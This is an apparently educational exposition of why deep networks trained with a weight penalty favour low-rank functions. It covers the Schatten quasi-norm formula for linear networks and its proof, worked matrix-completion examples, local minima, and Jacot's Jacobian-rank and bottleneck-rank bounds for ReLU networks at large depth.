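# Why deep networks trained with a weight penalty favour low-rank functions

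## Depth, weight penalties and rank

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Practitioners commonly add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty keeps the weights small and also changes which function training produces. In networks with many layers, a function that sends its input through a few dimensions has a lower penalty than one that uses many. In linear networks, the simplest kind, this becomes a preference for low-rank matrices. Researchers broadly agree that deep networks often end up with low rank, but they disagree about whether the penalty is the reason.

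### What a deep network computes

A fully connected network turns an input x, a list of numbers, into an output in L steps called layers, and L is the network's depth. Layer ℓ multiplies the current list by a weight matrix W_ℓ, adds a list of constants b_ℓ (the biases), and, except in the last layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry. In symbols, α_0 = x, z_ℓ = W_ℓ α_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ, α_ℓ = σ(z_ℓ) for ℓ < L, and the output is z_L. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Below, θ stands for all the weights and f_θ for the function they produce.

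Most of the theory uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Jacot (2022) points out in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* that ReLU networks compute exactly the functions that consist of finitely many linear pieces.

Without the ReLU and the biases, the network becomes linear, f_θ(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x, and multiplies its input by a single matrix whatever its depth. If the hidden layers are wide enough, adding depth to a linear network leaves the set of available functions unchanged, so any difference in the result must come from which function training picks. Linear networks are also a practical starting point because, as *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) observes, rigorous analysis of such choices is mostly limited to simple settings.

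### Many weight settings, one training set

A modern network usually has far more weights than training examples. In this overparameterised regime, infinitely many weight settings can fit the data perfectly. A training method's tendency to reach one kind of solution rather than another is called its implicit bias.

The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) proves that on a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to the solution closest to its starting point. For example, suppose the function f(x) = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 is trained on one example, the input (1, 2) with target 2. Any weights with θ_1 + 2θ_2 = 2 fit, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction in which the training error (the loss) falls fastest. Here that direction is always parallel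 to (1, 2), so the weights move in a straight line and stop at the nearest solution. From (0, 0) they reach (0.4, 0.8), and from (3, 0) they reach (2.8, −0.4).

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates explicit regularisation, which is written into the objective, from implicit regularisation, which comes from the algorithm's starting point, step size, noise, momentum and stopping time. But Jacot and others also use "implicit bias" when an explicit penalty on weights produces a preference among functions, because that preference is not itself written into the objective.

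### The weight penalty

The weight penalty is λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and λ > 0 sets its strength. Another name for it is L2 regularisation. Training then minimises C(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖², with C the loss on the training data. (Authors differ on whether to include the biases, and on whether to divide the penalty by the depth.)

In the one-example problem the penalty removes the dependence on the starting point. For a small λ there is a single best setting, which approaches (0.4, 0.8) as λ shrinks towards zero. This limit is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit. Gradient descent without a penalty finds the same point if it starts at zero. Much of the later argument is about how far this agreement extends.

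Weight decay is a rule about the update instead of the objective: at each step, shrink every weight by a fixed fraction. For plain gradient descent with step size η the two coincide, because a step on the penalised loss is

θ − η(∇C + 2λθ) = (1 − 2ηλ)θ − η∇C.

The factor (1 − 2ηλ) is the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no choice of λ makes the penalty reproduce this decay under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is rescaled too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. The paper's remedy, AdamW, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient.

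An analysis by Chen, Li and colleagues in *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) suggests that AdamW minimises the loss while keeping every weight below 1/λ in absolute value, in place of a penalty on the sum of squares, though they could not prove that it converges. For Muon, a newer optimiser, the corresponding limit is on how much each weight matrix can stretch any input. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes frontier training as now moving from AdamW to Muon, so theorems about the sum of squares do not automatically apply to the largest current models, even those trained with what is called "weight decay".

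### The cost of a function

The penalty applies to weights, but we want to know how it affects functions. Even for a single ReLU neuron, the same function can have different penalties, depending on the weights that represent it. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) opens its argument with this case. Let f(x) = v·max(0, w·x), where w is the list of incoming weights and v is the outgoing weight. For any γ > 0, dividing v by γ and multiplying w by γ leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, γt) = γ max(0, t).

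The penalty does change with γ. For v = 4 and w = (1, 0), the sum of squares is 16 + 1 = 17. With γ = 2 the weights become v = 2 and w = (2, 0), and the sum falls to 8. With γ = 4 it is back to 17, and it grows without limit as γ increases further. The smallest value is 2|v|‖w‖, here 8, reached when the incoming and outgoing weights are of equal size. This minimum is the same however the weights are rescaled, so it depends on the function rather than on the particular weights used to represent it.

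The general definition follows the same idea. The representation cost R(f; L) is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth L can compute f:

R(f; L) = min ‖θ‖² over all θ with f_θ = f.

With it, minimising over weights becomes minimising over functions in two lines:

min over θ of [C(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖²] = min over f of ( min over θ with f_θ = f of [C(f) + λ‖θ‖²] )

= min over f of [C(f) + λR(f; L)].

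The first line groups the weight settings by the function they compute. Within a group the loss is constant, so only the penalty varies, and its smallest value is R(f; L) by definition. The argument doesn't depend on ReLUs or on the form of the loss. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) uses the identity to compare architectures, since each architecture orders functions in its own way by the smallest penalty needed to represent them.

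The weight penalty can rank functions differently in two networks, and so favour different solutions, even when the data and the available functions are the same. Consider two networks for the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 2, each with two layers of weights and no ReLU. In a fully connected network with one output, the minimum penalty is twice the length of the vector (θ_1, θ_2). This is about 1.79 for (0.4, 0.8) and 2 for (0, 1), so the penalty favours (0.4, 0.8). In a diagonal network, each input has its own separate chain of two weights. The penalty for a slope a is smallest when both weights have size √|a|, which gives 2|a|. The total is 2(|θ_1| + |θ_2|), or 2.4 for (0.4, 0.8) and 2 for (0, 1), so the penalty now favours the solution that ignores the first input. Here too, training without a penalty gives the same answer. *Compressive Sensing* includes a theorem that gradient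 descent on a diagonal network, from small and equal starting weights, ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The two-line identity leaves open whether a minimiser exists, since a sequence of ever wider networks can approach a function that no finite network computes. Ongie and Parhi proved that one does exist for ReLU networks with depth two or more, under mild conditions on the loss, and that N² neurons per hidden layer are enough for N training examples. They left the biases out of the penalty and divided it by the depth. Jacot, Golikov and colleagues had earlier shown, in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, that the minimum stops falling once every hidden layer has N(N + 1) neurons, which is why the theory can be stated in terms of depth alone. Their experiments on handwritten digits needed far fewer neurons.

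### Singular values and rank

The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), a stretch by 3, and sends (1, −1) to itself, a stretch by 1. These two directions are perpendicular, and every other input is a combination of them, so the matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1. The numbers 3 and 1 are the matrix's singular values. Every matrix has perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors along those directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2.

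The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) doubles (1, 1) and sends (1, −1) to zero. Its singular values are 2 and 0, so its rank is 1 and it maps the whole plane onto a line. Changing the last entry from 1 to 1.01 makes the singular values about 2.005 and 0.005. The rank is then 2, but for practical purposes the matrix still behaves as if it had rank 1. Experimenters therefore usually report a measure of approximate rank, which gives little or no weight to singular values near zero.

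The rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so a linear network has low rank if any one of its weight matrices does. The representation cost of a linear network, meaning the smallest weight penalty with which it can represent a given matrix, depends only on the sum of that matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L, where L is the depth. For large L, this sum is close to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. Muon's limit instead caps the largest singular value of each weight matrix and does not penalise the number of nonzero ones. ReLU networks compute functions that are not matrices, so theorists have defined substitutes for rank. One is Jacot's bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which a function can pass its input.

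### Global and local minima

Results about representation cost concern the global minimum, the lowest value of the penalised loss over all weight settings. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach it, and can stop at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but higher than at some point further away.

Depth and the penalty together create such points. Suppose a network has three single weights in a row, their product w_1 w_2 w_3 should equal 1, and training minimises (w_1 w_2 w_3 − 1)² + 0.1(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²). At the global minimum each weight is about 0.96 and the value is about 0.29. Setting all three weights to zero gives the value 1, but this is a local minimum because the product of three small numbers is negligible beside the sum of their squares, so any small step away from zero raises the total. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the global minimum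 if all three weights start at 0.2, but converges to zero if they start at 0.05. With two weights and the same λ, zero is no longer a local minimum.

### Two accounts of the low-rank bias

On the norm account, trained networks have low rank because the solutions with the smallest weights do. Jacot, Dai and colleagues, and Ongie and Parhi all study that smallest-weight solution, as do Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index*, who compare networks with equal capacity but different representation costs. The account also covers some training without a penalty, because gradient descent with the logistic loss, a standard choice for classifiers, already favours a small sum of squared weights in ReLU and linear networks without skip connections. The training account instead attributes low rank to the path training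 takes, which depends on the starting point, the step size and the noise. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, trained linear networks with squared error and no penalty to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Starting from tiny weights, they obtained low-rank answers, with a stronger effect in deeper networks, and they came to doubt that any norm describes where training ends. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then proved that on some of these problems, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm of the learned matrix grows towards infinity while its rank essentially falls to the minimum. The two sets of theorems are compatible, since one concerns the minimum of a penalised loss and the other concerns training with no penalty. The accounts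 differ on what happens in real networks. Does low rank require the penalty, or does it appear without one and vary with the starting point and the step size? When the penalty is present, does training reach the global minimum or stop at a local one of a different rank? Does training find the dimension of the function behind the data, or one that is too low, given that a nonlinear function can fit any finite training set through a single dimension? Does the effect occur in the architectures people use, and does it improve predictions on new data?

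## Linear networks: an exact formula for the penalty

The norm account is strongest for linear networks, because there the representation cost has an exact formula. For a matrix A, this cost is the smallest sum of squared entries over all ways of writing A as a product W_L ⋯ W_1 of L matrices. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions, this minimum is

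R(A; L) = L (σ_1^{2/L} + σ_2^{2/L} + ⋯ + σ_r^{2/L}),

where σ_1 ≥ … ≥ σ_r are the nonzero singular values of A and r is its rank. The sum in brackets is the Schatten quasi-norm cost. It is the cost per layer, and the averaged penalty charges exactly this amount times λ.

### Proof

The following weights reach the stated value. The matrix A stretches r perpendicular input directions by σ_1, …, σ_r. The first layer turns these directions onto the coordinate axes and stretches axis i by σ_i^{1/L}. Each middle layer stretches axis i by σ_i^{1/L} again, and the last layer stretches it by the same factor, then turns the axes onto the output directions of A. After L layers the total stretch along direction i is σ_i, so the product is A. The sum of the squared entries of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, so the squared entries of each layer sum to σ_1^{2/L} + ⋯ + σ_r^{2/L}.

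The harder half is to show that no other factorisation is cheaper. The singular values of a product are not simply the products of the singular values. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have singular values 2 and 1, while their product has singular values 2 and 2 instead of 4 and 1. But there is an inequality between the two lists. The product of the k largest singular values of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a k-dimensional volume, and applying several matrices in turn multiplies these factors at most. Write τ_i for the product of the i-th singular values of all L layers. Then for every k,

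σ_1 ⋯ σ_k ≤ τ_1 ⋯ τ_k.

The same ordering holds for sums of powers: σ_1^p + ⋯ + σ_r^p ≤ τ_1^p + ⋯ + τ_r^p for every p > 0. Let D_i = p ln(τ_i/σ_i). Since e^x ≥ 1 + x, we have τ_i^p − σ_i^p ≥ σ_i^p D_i. By the volume inequality, every partial sum D_1 + ⋯ + D_k is non-negative. The positive weights σ_i^p decrease with i, so the weighted sum σ_1^p D_1 + ⋯ + σ_r^p D_r is also non-negative. Summing the bound on τ_i^p − σ_i^p over i then proves the result.

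Now set p = 2/L. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, applied to the squared i-th singular values of the L layers, gives

τ_i^{2/L} ≤ (1/L) (σ_i(W_1)² + ⋯ + σ_i(W_L)²).

Summing this over i gives at most 1/L times the sum of all squared weights. So every factorisation of A has a penalty of at least L(σ_1^{2/L} + ⋯ + σ_r^{2/L}), which completes the proof. In the example with entries (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two factors have a total penalty of 5 + 5 = 10, while the formula gives 2(2 + 2) = 8. Setting both factors to √2 times the identity reaches that value.

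The two means are equal only when all L numbers are equal, so in the factorisation with the smallest penalty, every layer has the same singular values σ_i^{1/L} and the same rank as A. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs*, use the fact that the layers are balanced in this way at every critical point of the penalised loss, where the gradient is zero. At such a point, either all the layers have low rank or none do.

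### Where the formula comes from

The result is older than the interest in deep linear networks. For two factors, Xu, Lin and Zha (2016), in *A Unified Convex Surrogate for the Schatten-p Norm*, credit Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola (2004) and Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010). Xu and colleagues proved it for any number of factors, as did Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016) independently, in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*. Both groups wanted faster algorithms for filling in large matrices such as tables of film ratings. The Schatten penalty approximates the rank better than the plain sum of singular values, but minimising it directly meant recomputing the singular values of the whole matrix at every step, which splitting the matrix into factors avoids.

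The split also worked on real data. Xu and colleagues tested a penalty with exponent 1/4, the exponent for a depth-8 linear network, on three sets of film ratings. The largest was a Netflix table of 480,189 by 17,770 entries, with about 1.2% of them known. Their method had the lowest test error on all three, ahead of methods based on the sum of singular values. They used a specialised optimiser, so the results support the penalty but don't show how gradient descent trains networks.

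Dai and colleagues restated the formula in 2021 as a theorem about networks, with the width condition above, and extended it to other linear architectures. They built on a 2018 paper by Gunasekar, Lee, Soudry and Srebro, which worked out the single-output case. The matrix then has one row and one singular value, the length of that row, so the penalty is L times the length to the power 2/L. Greater depth changes the penalty but not which of two functions has the larger one, so a fully connected linear network needs at least two outputs for depth to create a preference for low rank.

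### Depth two, greater depth and the limit

At depth 2 the exponent is 1, and the penalty per layer is the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm. This norm is convex, meaning that the norm of the average of two matrices is never more than the average of their norms. The penalised problem over matrices is therefore comparatively easy to solve if the loss is convex too.

Beyond depth 2, the penalty is not convex, because the average of two rank-1 matrices can have a larger penalty than either of them. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1 per layer at every depth. Their average has two singular values of ½ and a penalty per layer of 2 · (½)^{2/L}, which is 1 at depth 2, 1.41 at depth 4 and 1.74 at depth 10.

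As L grows, σ^{2/L} tends to 1 for every positive σ and stays at 0 for σ = 0, so the penalty per layer tends to the rank. Convergence is slow for very small singular values. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the penalty per layer at depth 2, 0.10 at depth 4, 0.40 at depth 10 and 0.91 at depth 100. Even a moderately deep network can therefore keep a small singular value with a fairly small penalty. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expands the penalty per layer in powers of 1/L, with the rank as the leading term.

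### Two missing entries

A 2 by 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and both off-diagonal entries missing can be completed in infinitely many ways. Filling the gaps with zeros gives the identity, and filling them with ones gives the all-ones matrix. The identity has singular values 1 and 1, so its penalty per layer is 2 at every depth. The all-ones matrix has one nonzero singular value, 2, so its penalty per layer is 2^{2/L}. The table lists the penalty per layer for these and two other completions.

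| Missing entries | Rank | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (identity) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ½ and ½ | 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 (all ones) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 and ½ | 1 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 1 |

No completion is cheaper than the all-ones matrix at any depth above 2, and the proof takes two steps. Any completion has diagonal sum 2, and the diagonal sum of a matrix never exceeds the sum of its singular values, so σ_1 + σ_2 ≥ 2. For an exponent p = 2/L below 1, two non-negative numbers also satisfy

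σ_1^p + σ_2^p ≥ (σ_1 + σ_2)^p,

because if u is the share of σ_1 in the total, then u^p + (1 − u)^p ≥ u + (1 − u) = 1. Together these give a cost of at least 2^{2/L}, which is what the all-ones matrix costs. Equality requires one singular value to be zero and the other to be 2, and only one other completion meets that condition, the one with −1 in both gaps. The penalty cannot choose between the two signs.

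At depth 2 the second step adds nothing, and many completions tie. Every completion with the same number t in both gaps, where t lies between −1 and 1, has singular values 1 + t and 1 − t and a penalty of 2. The nuclear norm therefore doesn't determine whether the answer has rank 1 or rank 2 here, but adding a third layer does.

Three layers are not always enough for the lowest-rank fit to have the smallest penalty. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has first row (0.1, 1) and second row (1, ?), where the last entry is unknown. The only rank-1 completion has 10 in the gap, and its singular value is 10.1. At depth 6 its penalty is 2.16 per layer, while a rank-2 completion with 0.5 in the gap has a penalty of 1.99. At depth 7 the rank-1 penalty falls to 1.94, the smallest of any completion. So in a shallow linear network, a higher-rank fit can be the minimum-norm solution when the lowest-rank fits need much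 larger singular values.

### Diagonal networks

In a diagonal linear network of depth L, each input passes through its own chain of L weights. If the product of those weights is a, their penalty is at least L|a|^{2/L} by the same inequality of means, and weights of equal magnitude reach that minimum. The minimum penalty for a single-output diagonal network with slopes a_i is therefore L times the sum of |a_i|^{2/L}. This is the Schatten formula with slopes in place of singular values. For large L the sum approaches the number of nonzero slopes, so the penalty favours functions that depend on few of their inputs.

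When the diagonal networks that Dai and colleagues analysed have several outputs, they end in one full weight matrix, and the column lengths of A replace the slopes in the penalty. In the example with two missing entries, the penalty then favours the identity over the lower-rank all-ones matrix. Every column contains a known 1, so its length is at least 1. The identity attains this minimum and has a penalty of 2 per layer, while the all-ones matrix has columns of length √2 and a penalty of 2 · 2^{1/L} per layer, or 2.38 at depth 4. A diagonal network with a weight penalty therefore fills the gaps with zeros, whereas a fully connected network deeper than 2 fills them with ones. The preference for low rank depends on how the layers are connected as well as on the penalty.

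Dai and colleagues also asked which costs a linear network can have at all. A single-output linear network whose paths all have equal length, and which shares no weights, can rank functions by the sum of |a_i|^p only if 2/p is a whole number. (Their theorems also cover linear networks with skip connections, whose cost lies between those of a shallower and a deeper network.)

### From the cost to a trained matrix

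A trained network minimises the data loss and the penalty together. The effect is easiest to see when all entries of a target matrix Y are known and the objective is half the squared error plus the averaged penalty. The best matrix keeps the singular directions of Y, and each singular value y of Y turns into the number s that minimises

½(s − y)² + λ s^{2/L}.

For λ = 0.4 and the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1, this gives:

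| Depth | 3 becomes | 1 becomes | Values below this become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 3 | 1 | 0.89 |

At depth 2 the penalty subtracts 0.4 from every singular value. Shang and colleagues call this over-penalising the large ones, which is why they wanted a different penalty. Deeper networks leave the large singular values almost unchanged and set more of the small ones to zero. The cutoff is also abrupt. At depth 4, a singular value just below 0.81 becomes 0, and one just above it becomes about 0.54.

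For a target exactly at the cutoff, the two answers tie. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that for almost every target, all global minima of the penalised problem compute the same matrix, so such ties are exceptional. That matrix is zero if λ exceeds a critical value, which is about 2.83 in the depth-4 example.

Whether gradient descent is sure to reach the global minimum depends on the depth. At depth 2 the penalised problem has only global minima and saddles from which the loss falls in some direction, and gradient descent from a random start avoids such saddles with probability 1. At greater depths there are local minima of different ranks. The example at depth 4 has three, in which the network keeps both singular values, keeps only the larger, or outputs zero. Keeping only the smaller is not a local minimum, because, according to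 *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025), a critical point that keeps anything other than the largest singular values of the target is a saddle.

When some entries are missing, Wang and Jacot compare the rank of each local minimum with r*, the lowest rank of any matrix that fits the known entries. Minima of rank below r* cannot fit the data. Training avoids them when λ is small enough, because it first fits the data almost as if there were no penalty and then shrinks the weights among the solutions that fit. Minima of rank above r* are harder to avoid because they fit the data to within an error of order λ. As λ shrinks to zero, there is always a continuous path of local minima that leads to a fit of rank r*. But finding a lowest-rank fit is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always succeeds, and there is no reason to expect gradient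 descent to reach that path every time.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) use the formula in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* to estimate how long the two stages take. In their theorems for linear classifiers, the time needed to bring the loss down to ε grows only with log(1/ε), while the Schatten cost approaches its final value much more slowly, as a power of time. They propose this difference in speed as an explanation of grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data rises long after it has fitted the training data. Both theorems rest on assumptions about the late stage of training, so they show only that the penalty can work this slowly.

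### Why the rank cannot fall too low

A linear network whose rank is lower than the data require always has some training error. Suppose the three inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) should each map to themselves. Only the identity matrix does this, and it has rank 3. A rank-2 matrix has a total squared error of at least 1, because it can't match all three of the identity's singular values, which each equal 1. A λ that is too large can still push the network to rank 2, but the problem shows up in the training error and can be fixed by lowering λ.

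The protection is a little weaker when entries are missing. Suppose the known entries are the first row (0, 1) and the first entry of the second row, 1. No completion has rank 1, but the rank-1 matrix with rows (0.1, 1) and (1, 10) has an error of only 0.1 on one known entry, and a larger missing entry allows an error as small as we like. At a fixed depth, the large entry adds to the penalty, so for small enough λ the exact rank-2 fit has the lower total of error and penalty. If λ stays fixed under the averaged penalty while the depth grows, the size of the entry matters less and less, and eventually the rank-1 matrix has the lower total. Razin and Cohen describe a similar effect in training without a penalty, where norms can grow without limit while the rank falls.

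A ReLU network has no such protection, even when the data completely determine the linear answer. Jacot points out that it can fit any data set through a single number, by mapping the data points to different positions on a line and then mapping those positions to the required outputs. For the three inputs above, it can compute t = x_2 + 2x_3, which equals 0, 1 and 2. The remaining layers then map t to a bent path through (1, 0, 0) at t = 0, (0, 1, 0) at t = 1 and (0, 0, 1) at t = 2. This function has zero training error and bottleneck rank 1, whereas the linear network needed rank 3.

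## Nonlinear networks: what the penalty measures at infinite depth

In a linear network, the cost per layer, R(A; L)/L, tends to the rank of the matrix as the depth grows. For ReLU networks deeper than two layers, nobody has found an exact formula for the representation cost, so Jacot studied only the limit of the cost per layer at large depth. This limit lies between two notions of rank for nonlinear functions. For many functions the two ranks are equal, so the limit is known exactly. For the rest, its value is only conjectured.

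### Two ranks for a nonlinear function

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function f. On each piece, f(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A is the Jacobian of f, the table of its partial derivatives. The Jacobian rank of f is the largest rank of A on any piece. It is the largest number of dimensions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly.

The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k such that f(x) = h(g(x)) for every input x, where g turns the input into k numbers and h turns those numbers into the output. Both g and h must be continuous and have finitely many linear pieces. If f(x) = Ax + b, the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank both equal the rank of A.

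The Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h(g(x)) is the Jacobian of h times the Jacobian of g. The Jacobian of g has only k rows, so the product has rank at most k.

The bottleneck rank can be larger than the Jacobian rank. The simplest example is the function that returns every point of a circle unchanged. An input on the circle can move only along the curve, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2, because one number is not enough to distinguish all the points of a circle. Suppose g continuously assigns a number to each point p, and let d(p) be g(p) minus the value of g at the opposite point. Moving p halfway round the circle reverses the sign of d, so d must be zero somewhere on the way. There, g gives two opposite points the same number, and no h can send them back to different places.

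Jacot also gives an example on the whole plane. The printed definition has its two cases the wrong way round, which makes the function jump across the axes. The corrected version keeps the sign of each coordinate and replaces both absolute values with the smaller one, so (5, 2) becomes (2, 2) and (−1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). On each piece the output depends on only one coordinate, so the Jacobian rank is 1, but the bottleneck rank is 2. Every output lies on one of the two diagonals of the plane, and points already on a diagonal stay where they are. If the bottleneck rank were 1, g would therefore have to give every point of the diagonals a different number. The diagonals form four arms that meet at the origin, and along each arm g would have to steadily increase or steadily decrease from its value at the origin. It would change in the same direction along at least two arms, and so give some points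 on them the same number.

Jacot imposes four conditions on any notion of rank for such functions. It should be a whole number, and it should equal the rank of A when f(x) = Ax + b. The rank of a composition should not exceed the rank of either function, and the rank of a sum should not exceed the sum of the ranks. The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank both meet these conditions. Applying an invertible function to the input or output therefore leaves the rank unchanged, because composition cannot raise the rank, and composing with the inverse recovers the original function.

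### The theorem

For any function f with finitely many linear pieces, any bounded region of inputs, and networks wide enough to compute f there, Jacot proved that

Jacobian rank of f ≤ limit of R(f; L)/L ≤ bottleneck rank of f.

The result covers the ReLU and its leaky variants, which multiply negative numbers by a constant between −1 and 1. The bounds hold whether or not the penalty includes the biases, as Ongie and Parhi note.

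The upper bound comes from building a network. Let k be the bottleneck rank and write f(x) = h(g(x)) with k numbers in the middle. A few layers compute g and a few more compute h, and the layers between them only have to copy k numbers. On a bounded region, a large enough bias at the end of g makes all k numbers positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. A copying layer can then use the k by k identity matrix, whose squared entries sum to k. If the layers for g number L_g and have penalty P_g, and those for h number L_h and have penalty P_h, the total is

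P_g + k(L − L_g − L_h) + P_h.

Only the middle term grows with L, so the cost per layer tends to k.

Shrinking the numbers before copying them would not reduce the total penalty. A layer that multiplies a number by 0.9 has a penalty of 0.81, but a later layer must then multiply by 1/0.9, with a penalty of 1.23. The total is 2.04, compared with 2 for two plain copies. The end sections can also be short. According to the results that Ongie and Parhi collect, three layers are enough to compute any function of 2 to 11 inputs with finitely many linear pieces, and four are enough for 50 inputs.

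The lower bound applies the linear formula to the derivative at a single input x. Near x each ReLU is either on, and passes its number through, or off, and outputs zero. The network therefore acts as a linear one, with Jacobian

Jf(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1,

where each D_ℓ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Group the factors as L matrices, W_L and the products D_ℓ W_ℓ. Multiplying by D_ℓ only sets some rows to zero, so it cannot increase the sum of squares. The linear formula says that L matrices with product Jf(x) have squared entries that sum to at least L times the Schatten quasi-norm cost of Jf(x). So

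R(f; L)/L ≥ s_1^{2/L} + s_2^{2/L} + ⋯,

where s_1, s_2, … are the nonzero singular values of Jf(x). As L grows, the right-hand side tends to the rank of Jf(x). Choosing x on the piece where this rank is largest gives the Jacobian rank.

The function f(x_1, x_2) = (|x_1|, |x_1|) illustrates both bounds. One network for it computes max(0, x_1) and max(0, −x_1) in the first layer, adds them in the second, copies the sum through L − 3 layers, and writes it out twice in the last. The penalties for these four steps are 2, 2, L − 3 and 2, so the total is L + 3, or 1 + 3/L per layer. The only nonzero singular value of the Jacobian is √2, which gives a lower bound of 2^{1/L} per layer. The smallest possible penalty per layer is between 1.07 and 1.3 at depth 10, and between 1.007 and 1.03 at depth 100.

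### Functions with a known limit

If the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank of a function agree, the limit is their common value. Jacot identifies one large class of functions for which they agree, those of the form f(x) = ψ(A φ(x)), where φ and ψ are invertible and piecewise linear and A is a matrix. The limit is then the rank of A. For example, the limit is 1 for a function that flattens a crumpled sheet, drops one of its two coordinates and bends the resulting line into a curve in space.

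Functions with a single output form another such class. If the function is not constant, its Jacobian rank is 1 somewhere and its bottleneck rank cannot exceed 1, so the limit is 1. At infinite depth the cost per layer is therefore the same for all non-constant functions with one output, as it is in linear networks.

At a fixed depth, however, the penalties needed to represent such functions can differ enormously. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) construct a family of functions with 2d inputs and one output that depth-3 networks can approximate with a penalty polynomial in d. Depth-2 networks of any width need a penalty that grows at least as fast as 2^{c·d·log d}, for some constant c, even for a rough approximation. On an input distribution chosen to make the proofs easier, a learner that fits the data while keeping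 the weights small also needs exponentially many examples at depth 2 for some functions that it can learn from polynomially many at depth 3. Any function it can learn from polynomially many examples at depth 2, it can also learn from polynomially many at depth 3. The limit at infinite depth doesn't reflect these differences, so for functions with one output, only the finite-depth part of the penalty can rank them.

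### The conjecture

For the circle and for the map of the plane, the theorem shows only that the limit is between 1 and 2. Jacot conjectured that it always equals the bottleneck rank, which would make it 2 in both cases. The limit is known to have three of the four properties of a rank, but no proof rules out a value such as 1.5.

The conjecture rests on how the penalty grows with depth. Suppose a network already computes f with the smallest possible penalty, and we add one more layer. That layer adds the least penalty if it copies its input, and the amount it adds equals the number of dimensions the data occupy at that point. The extra layers therefore belong where the data occupy the fewest dimensions. The smallest number of dimensions through which f can pass is its bottleneck rank.

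The lower bound falls short of this because it uses one input at a time. At each point of the circle, the network has to preserve only one direction, and the linear formula counts only that one. But the network also has to keep opposite points of the circle apart, which takes a second number, and the Jacobian at a single input does not reflect that requirement. A proof would have to compare the network's behaviour at several inputs at once.

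For networks whose total penalty is at most the depth L plus a constant, the slowest growth possible for a function that is not constant, Jacot proved that the features in some layer lie close to a single direction. The features are the numbers that the layer's neurons output. For any set of inputs with differing outputs, the second singular value of that layer's feature matrix is at most of order L^{−1/4} times the first. With a penalty of about 1 per layer, a network cannot maintain a sizeable second direction for long, because each layer in which that direction stays above a fixed size reduces the total size of the features, which would reach zero after finitely many such layers.

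This supports the conjecture in the rank-1 case but does not settle it. The remainder, of order L^{−1/4}, is still about 0.1 at depth 10,000, and it could carry information that later layers amplify. Ongie and Parhi still reported the conjecture as unproved in 2026. Their version also includes the claim that the cost per layer converges.

### A cost that is not a norm

At depth 2 and above, two facts about the cost follow directly from how one can build networks. Multiplying a function by a constant a multiplies its cost by |a|^{2/L}, because it is enough to scale each of the L layers by |a|^{1/L}. The cost of f + g is at most the cost of f plus the cost of g, because the two networks can run side by side and add their outputs in the last layer. (Here the penalty leaves out the biases, as in the work of Ongie and Parhi.)

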